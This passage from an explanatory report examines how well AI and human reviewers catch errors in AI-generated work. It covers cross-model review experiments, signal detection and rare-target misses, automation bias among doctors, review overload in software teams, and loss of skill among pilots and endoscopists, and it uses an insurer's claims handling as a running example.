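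Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song tested ten kinds of review three times on each piece, for a total of 900 sessions. The table shows seven of the ten kinds of review. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its flags that matched a planted error.

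| Reviewer | F1 score | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude as a sub-agent | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 39.8% |

A fresh session raised the F1 score by only 1.5 percentage points over review in the same conversation, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 scored another 3.5 points higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and its score was lower. Claude had instructions to focus on parts it hadn't flagged before in that review, so it may have left out errors it had already reported.

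Song's experiment is weak evidence about deference because the sub-agent, which worked under another agent's direction, also saw the original request, while the fresh-session reviewer did not. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers who could see previous conclusions simply confirmed them.

Using two models gave a clearer improvement. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 percent), a statistically significant difference. However, the GPT-5.4 review alone also found 64. The mixed pair found only about 4 percentage points more of the errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining different models.

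Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors. Given how many each missed, about 54 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent. The reviewers did seem to have different strengths. Every reviewer from another company scored higher than every Claude reviewer on the tutorials, while Claude in a fresh session scored highest on programs. The outside reviewers also made a new kind of mistake. About 9 percent of their false alarms appeared to come from gaps in their own knowledge, usually a claim that some feature or tool did not exist.

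These results warrant caution. Song could not check the Claude records against the model's original output, and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The program that counted caught errors compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews in the run used for the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude caught. In older data on 900 answers, 649 of them wrong, Song found that a mixed pair caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

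### Checks against a written specification

A reviewer with only the code can see whether it is coherent, but not whether it does what its owner wanted. Zietsman therefore argues for executable specifications. A person writes down what the program must do in a particular situation, and a computer runs the program and checks the result against that requirement. The insurer could specify that the system must not approve full payment when the policy excludes slow leaks and the plumber reports months of dripping. The test will fail if the system approves full payment, even if every available model misunderstands slow leaks.

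Zietsman tested AI reviewers in three small experiments, each with five short programs that had one planted error apiece. The first used familiar programming mistakes, and Claude caught all of them in every run. The second used errors that broke specialist conventions. Claude always caught three of these and usually caught a fourth, but it never noticed that one program calculated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use.

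The third experiment compared four AI reviewers. Each reviewed every program five times without a specification.

| Rule that the program broke | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
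| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Using a different model as a reviewer helped with the fuel rule. The program had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude confidently called the swapped figures official in all five reviews. Gemini caught the mistake every time. But all the reviewers missed the rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, so adding more of these reviewers would not have helped.

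The written tests caught every error in all three experiments. Zietsman admits that this comparison is unfair to the AI reviewers, because whoever wrote the tests knew where the errors were. The experiments show that a test works once somebody has thought of the right rule, but they don't measure how often people will think of it. Tests written by AI may also fail to cover the cases that the code gets wrong. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which test suites written by language models mirrored the models' own patterns of error.

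Specifications can be incomplete in several ways. Zietsman proposes five classes of defect that they may miss:

- Situations that someone could have specified but didn't.
- Combinations of inputs too numerous to specify at a reasonable cost.
- Faults that appear only when the system is running, such as two processes interfering with each other.
- Structural problems that make code harder to maintain without changing its results.
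- Errors in the specification itself.

A test gives false reassurance about the last class of defect. If the insurer's rule said to refuse every claim that mentions dripping, the system would pass its test by refusing a householder whose pipe burst and then dripped. Someone would have to notice that the rule was wrong, perhaps after a complaint. Zietsman thinks AI reviewers are most useful for structural problems, where people often haven't written down the intended design. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the classification on real defects.

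### When AI reviewers add information

AI reviewers can still find errors that people have overlooked. Zietsman cites *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, a 2025 study by Maaz and colleagues that used AI agents to find bugs that developers had missed in published Python software. In property-based testing, a program tries many inputs to see whether any breaks a general rule, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. When a test fails, developers can run the failing input themselves, so they don't have to trust the agent's opinion.

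AI reviewers can also find a large share of the errors in ordinary text, but they also raise many false alarms. Song had models review analyses of 12 news articles and compared their flags with 43 errors identified from the work of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Over three rounds, GPT-5.4 found 33 of the errors, and adding Claude's three rounds brought the total to 37. But only about one flag in seven matched a known error, so someone would still have to sort through the rest. No human reviewers took the same test, so we can't tell how many of these errors people would have missed.

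A model can check its own work better when it has a more specific question to answer. Jin and colleagues had each model answer the medical question again, then used any disagreement between the two answers to identify a detail in the image that would settle it. A fresh session examined that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determined whether the observation supported the original answer. This procedure withdrew approval from 24 percent of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also from 12 percent of the correct ones.

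The insurer could use the same approach by asking a fresh session, without showing it the draft, when the plumber said the dripping began. If the reply is "several months before the claim", the handler can confirm it on page eleven and see that the draft is wrong.

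## Why people miss errors in AI work that is usually right

A claims handler who knows perfectly well how to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe can still approve the wrong payment, because almost every other draft that week was correct. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct items. That is a d′ of about 2.9, far better than the handler in the first example. If the reviewer checks 1,000 items, the average results depend heavily on how many of them are wrong:

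| Items that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 of 1 | 50 | 98% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but in the last row they raise about 55 false alarms for each error they catch. Each false alarm means reopening a file, phoning a plumber or holding up a customer's money. After a few weeks, most people would start to approve drafts they had doubts about.

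That can even be the sensible thing to do. Call the share of wrong items e. In signal detection theory, total costs are lowest if the reviewer flags an item only when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely an impression of wrongness is to come from a wrong item as from a correct one. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. When 1 percent of items are wrong, our reviewer does best by flagging items with a likelihood ratio above about 1, which catches 93 percent of errors and flags 7 percent of correct items. When 0.1 percent are wrong, the best threshold rises to about 10. The reviewer then needs much stronger evidence to flag an item, and catches 75 percent of errors while flagging 1 percent of correct items.

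If an AI starts making a tenth as many errors, the share its reviewer misses can rise from 7 to 25 percent, even if the reviewer is as skilled and careful as before. The better AI still leaves fewer uncaught errors, but the reduction is about 65 percent instead of the 90 percent it would be if the miss rate had stayed at 7 percent.

### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Psychologists have found the same tendency in the laboratory. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on empty displays when tools were rare.

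People miss rare targets mostly because they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers' thresholds moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since small studies reported the biggest shifts and journals may not have published small studies that found little.

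The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches people to expect nothing. Office reviewers seldom get feedback this quickly, so the experiments may overstate the shift among them. But an insurer that complains to handlers about every false alarm and never finds out about the misses could well cause the same shift in them.

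Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. North American breast cancer screening finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues in which specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers that the researchers had slipped into their normal clinical work. They missed 12 percent of the same cancers when cancers were common.

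The overall error rate can be misleading, because people seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If an insurer's model gets 2 percent of drafts wrong, its handlers may be quite alert to the usual mistakes but still miss a misread plumber's note, which might turn up once in 2,000 files.

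*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful reading of the laboratory results. It attributes many misses to haste, because searchers who could take back an answer often did. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their last answer did not remove the problem. The same option would probably help someone checking AI work who answered too quickly, but not someone who stopped reading before reaching the error.

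Attempts to offset the effect of rarity have mostly disappointed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven methods that Wolfe and others tried raised the detection of rare targets. Slower responses and working in pairs were among those that failed. The successful method mixed in short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback, but it also produced more false alarms, as we would expect if it simply moved people's threshold for reporting a target back down. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success from scattering known targets among the ordinary searches. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones, so planting fake invoices may do little to help people catch slow leaks.

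### Long periods of watching

People can also miss more the longer they watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. Some of the decline in such experiments again comes from a shift in threshold. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people can also lose sensitivity, mainly when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard.

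We should be careful about applying this to paperwork. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments vanish, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A claims file also stays in front of its reader. The experiments are more like supervising a fast-moving AI agent.

### Following wrong advice and overlooking what nobody flagged

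In most offices, an AI system has already given its opinion before the reviewer starts, which leaves room for automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a claims handler who never looks for a plumber's note because the AI's summary doesn't mention it makes an omission error.

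In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts their explanation that people rely too much on automation and accept its advice uncritically because of how they divide limited attention. People skip their own check most often when they have a lot else to do. On this account even conscientious people are at risk, because the attention they give to a difficult claim has to come from one that looks easy.

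An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, from before language models reached most clinics, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

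| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was fake, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a commercial product's would be.

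Trials with language models have since found the same kind of harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20).

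Since only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points, if the doctors did equally well on the rest. Because every doctor in the trial had AI advice, the results don't show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions unaided, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

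In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of those cases, or 65 percent. Doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in its cited sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so doctors already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

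In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and made only 29 changes in the right direction. The 7 percent doesn't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than the dermatologists, whose 35 percent is a share of only the cases where deferring would do damage. The pathologists' rate is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong to begin with. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

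The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If reviewers can approve an output with one click but must fill in a form with fourteen boxes to object, they will probably let more errors through.

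*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some counter-evidence from a trial in which a chatbot assisted consultations with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been used and did little better than guessing, so the doctors evidently weren't copying its text wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, though.

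Two features of the experiments limit what an insurer can learn from them. They mostly test wrong advice, so we know less about what people overlook when the AI leaves something out. The errors were also common, making up as many as half of all recommendations in the Pakistani trial. A handler who sees one wrong draft in a hundred has better reason to trust the AI and, based on the evidence about rare targets, would probably notice an even smaller share of its mistakes.

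### More work than reviewers can read

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21.

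The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

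On these figures, roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. Typical reviewers still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems unlikely that people with twice as much to read were reading everything as closely as before, though an approval without comment may follow a careful reading. Automated reviewers made up for some of the lost human review, but they may have missed the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

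He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The share of changes that were "reverts", which undo an earlier faulty change, fell slightly. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted, or merged, fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they treat as essentially flat.

A steady merge rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers are catching faults, because a reviewer who has stopped looking closely will merge almost anything. The revert rate is more informative, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the whole change. If reviewers miss a fault that makes invoices slightly wrong, and no customer complains, it doesn't appear in the revert rate. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while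 all changes rose to 1.8 times. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

One study found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within 7 or 14 days. This is mildly reassuring about faults that appear quickly.

Reviewers at this company did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four out of five coding agents than on human work, although the agents' changes were merged sooner.

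Reviewers seem to be checking all code less closely, whether or not AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024, before AI agents came into use. For code with no trace of AI, the figure was 46 percent. Some of that code may have involved AI that left no trace, and larger changes may attract fewer comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it studied, most changes by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review, and contributors who did not own the code got theirs through faster than core members.

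### When a person improves on the AI

An organisation that adds a reviewer to an AI system presumably expects the reviewer and AI together to do better than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding of three aims for oversight. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails. The second is detecting errors, and the hardest is synergy, where the person and AI together outperform either one alone.

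A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone was better.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. Let h be the share of the AI's errors that a person catches and puts right, and f the share of its correct outputs that the person spoils. The person makes the results more accurate only if

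e × h > (1 − e) × f

The reviewer described at the start catches 90 percent of errors and flags 5 percent of correct items. If every flag leads to a changed answer and the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer corrects 9 items in 1,000 and makes about 50 correct ones wrong, so the insurer would be better off without the review. In that case, the review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong more than about 5.3 percent of the time. If a flag leads to a second look instead of an immediate change, most of those 50 correct drafts will be left unchanged.

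Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors had a median score of 76 percent and the rest 74 percent, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. The doctors with access made little use of a tool that was better at diagnosis than they were.

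Two later trials, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found more benefit from AI help. In the 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, though they took longer to make them. In the 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Doctors using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists reached 83 percent accuracy with AI help, but the AI system itself was right on about 88 percent of the 192 questions for which three doctors had rated its sources.

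*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors may gain more when they are trained in AI or when the workflow is built for collaboration. Judging by the arithmetic, the person also needs to know something the AI doesn't. For example, a handler who can phone the plumber can learn things that aren't in the file.

A reviewer's presence is therefore poor evidence that results have improved. Reviewers can still be useful, though. These trials count every mistake equally, but an insurer may accept a few needless delays to stop one ruinous payment.

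### What explanations, warnings and first judgements achieve

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI help, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The last column covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

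| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists did best when GPT-4 showed step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned that way. The benefit remained after one statistical adjustment for this. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit, but this also excluded cases where the reasoning could have helped most. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Explanations may have improved their results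 mainly by making good advice better.

Radiologists who received a ready-made, ranked list of possible diagnoses accepted its wrong first entry most of the time, even though doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon.

Other studies also cast doubt on whether explanations protect against errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice, and another by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with whatever diagnosis they saw. The dermatologists' results suggest that citations can have the same effect. Explanations give a reviewer something to check, but they also make an answer more persuasive, and a busy reviewer may be persuaded without checking.

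Better evidence supports warnings about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light with a score for each recommendation. That group did 7.6 points better (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

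The lights came from the average rating of three language models from different families, so they should work well for mistakes that other models can detect. If all three models misread the plumber's note in the same way, the handler will get a green light on a wrong draft and may check it less carefully than with no light. The researchers planted the errors used in the trial, and other models may catch these more easily than errors that models make naturally.

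Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's guarantees that they look at the evidence at least once. The dermatologists and the pathologists both worked this way and still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how many more they would have given up. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* tested both orders, and both improved diagnosis.

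Having handlers record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has no proven effect on accuracy, but it lets the insurer measure how often they were right at first and how often they then switched to a wrong answer. This takes time, because forming an independent view of a claim is most of the work of settling it. Reviewers with twice as many items as before could do it only for a sample.

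## How checking skill is lost or never acquired

Asking claims handlers to decide before they see the AI's draft helps only if they can decide correctly. An experienced handler who stops settling claims may gradually lose the ability to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe, and a new handler who has only approved drafts may never gain it. Most of the research on these problems comes from aviation, medicine and education, and some of it is much older than language models.

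### Which skills fade first

People lose a good deal of skill when they stop using it, and they seem to lose accuracy and judgement faster than speed and physical technique. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles in which people learned a skill, went without practice and then took another test. To compare different tasks, they divided the fall in each group's average score by the standard deviation of individual scores.

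| Type of task | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.75 |
| Cognitive | 1.15 |
| Scored by speed | 0.32 |
| Scored by accuracy | 1.00 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an average trainee whose score drops by 1.15 standard deviations falls below about 87 percent of a newly trained group, and one whose score drops by 0.75 falls below about 77 percent. Working out what a plumber's note means is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters more than speed, and skills of that kind fade quickly.

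Overlearning, which means practising a task well beyond the first correct attempt, slows the loss. Mental rehearsal may slow it too. Some researchers had expected cognitive skills to outlast physical ones because people can rehearse them in their heads, but Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people did so. A handler gets some of this rehearsal by thinking through every draft, but not by just clicking "approve".

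These figures are a poor guide to how fast experienced staff lose skill. About 88 percent of the results came from laboratories, half covered a gap of a week or less, and only three covered more than a year. A volunteer who has just learned an artificial task has had far less practice than a claims handler with twenty years' experience.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use, and half of the speed after about 13 months. It covers only skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to surgery than to paperwork.

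The evidence is mixed on whether people lose skill at fixed sequences of steps, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, faster than skill at open-ended tasks, such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found, to their surprise, that skill at fixed sequences lasted better, but *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports the opposite.

### Pilots who supervise the autopilot

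People who work with AI usually stay on the job and watch a system do what they used to do, much as airline pilots watch an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without the automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours each.

Most of the pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off, but the group made few serious errors when they had to fly without either.

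The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, 15 of the 16 tuned the older radio equipment correctly, so they still knew how to operate it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant navigation error.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly switching off the warnings for them. This part of the experiment resembles checking an AI's work, because the pilots had to notice that a reading was wrong and then find out why.

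| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% |

During the first two faults, other cockpit instruments showed the correct readings. The five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter all strayed from their assigned altitude. A claims handler could fail in the same way by sensing something odd about a claim but not looking for the document that would settle it.

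Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Following the automation closely may preserve the skill, or distractible people may make more mistakes in general. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others that did measure loss, by testing newly trained pilots after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had become significantly worse.

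### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without this help after getting used to it.

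The study took place at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. Nineteen doctors took part, each with at least 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. After the introduction they had the AI on some days but not on others, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

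Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor overlooked, so the doctors' miss rate can't be calculated from this detection rate alone. If 40 percent of patients in each period had an adenoma, the miss rate would have risen from 29 to 44 percent.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections from critics. One is that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. If half the patients in the first period were that old, the share would have to drop to about a quarter in the second to explain the whole fall in detection.

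The researchers adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. The objection therefore applies mainly to differences that age group and sex don't capture, such as the reason for the examination.

The study was also small and short. In the second period, the doctors performed an average of only 34 examinations each without AI, so a few doctors with unusual results could have shifted the overall result. The study ran from September to March, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

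Critics also point out that two secondary results, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker for advanced growths because they are less common, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in their detection.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular users of AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. If the doctors hurried when they worked without AI, they could have found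 fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

### The Norwegian trial

A larger trial in Norway found no significant change in doctors' performance after they stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors at three clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. At the start, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research.

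Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. In total they performed 5,013. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps include adenomas and some other growths.)

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
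| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was still above its starting level, but this gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' rate barely moved. Individual results varied much more, with three of the six experienced doctors getting worse and three improving.

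We can estimate how large a change each study could have detected. With n₁ examinations before AI, n₂ after it and a starting detection rate of p, the smallest change that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80 percent chance of crossing it. The formula treats every examination as independent, so it slightly overstates precision when the same doctor performs many of them.

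| Comparison | Examinations before and after | Observed change | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 795 and 648 | −6.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Norway, experienced | 1,075 and 1,045 | −1.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Norway, less experienced | 678 and 476 | +4.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Norway, all | 1,753 and 1,521 | +0.3 points | 4.5 points |

Neither study could reliably detect a loss of 2 or 3 points. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial around a change of 5 points, but by this calculation the trial could reliably detect that change only with both groups combined.

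The two results are also partly compatible, because a fall of 3 percentage points would fit the confidence intervals of both studies. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that range corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23.1 percent, so a fall of 6 points is unlikely in Norway.

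The Polish study also measured doctors while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured them after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work unaided again. The final phase of their study gave doctors months to recover, so its average might not show poor performance in the first two weeks. Those weeks would matter most to an insurer whose AI service went down for two days.

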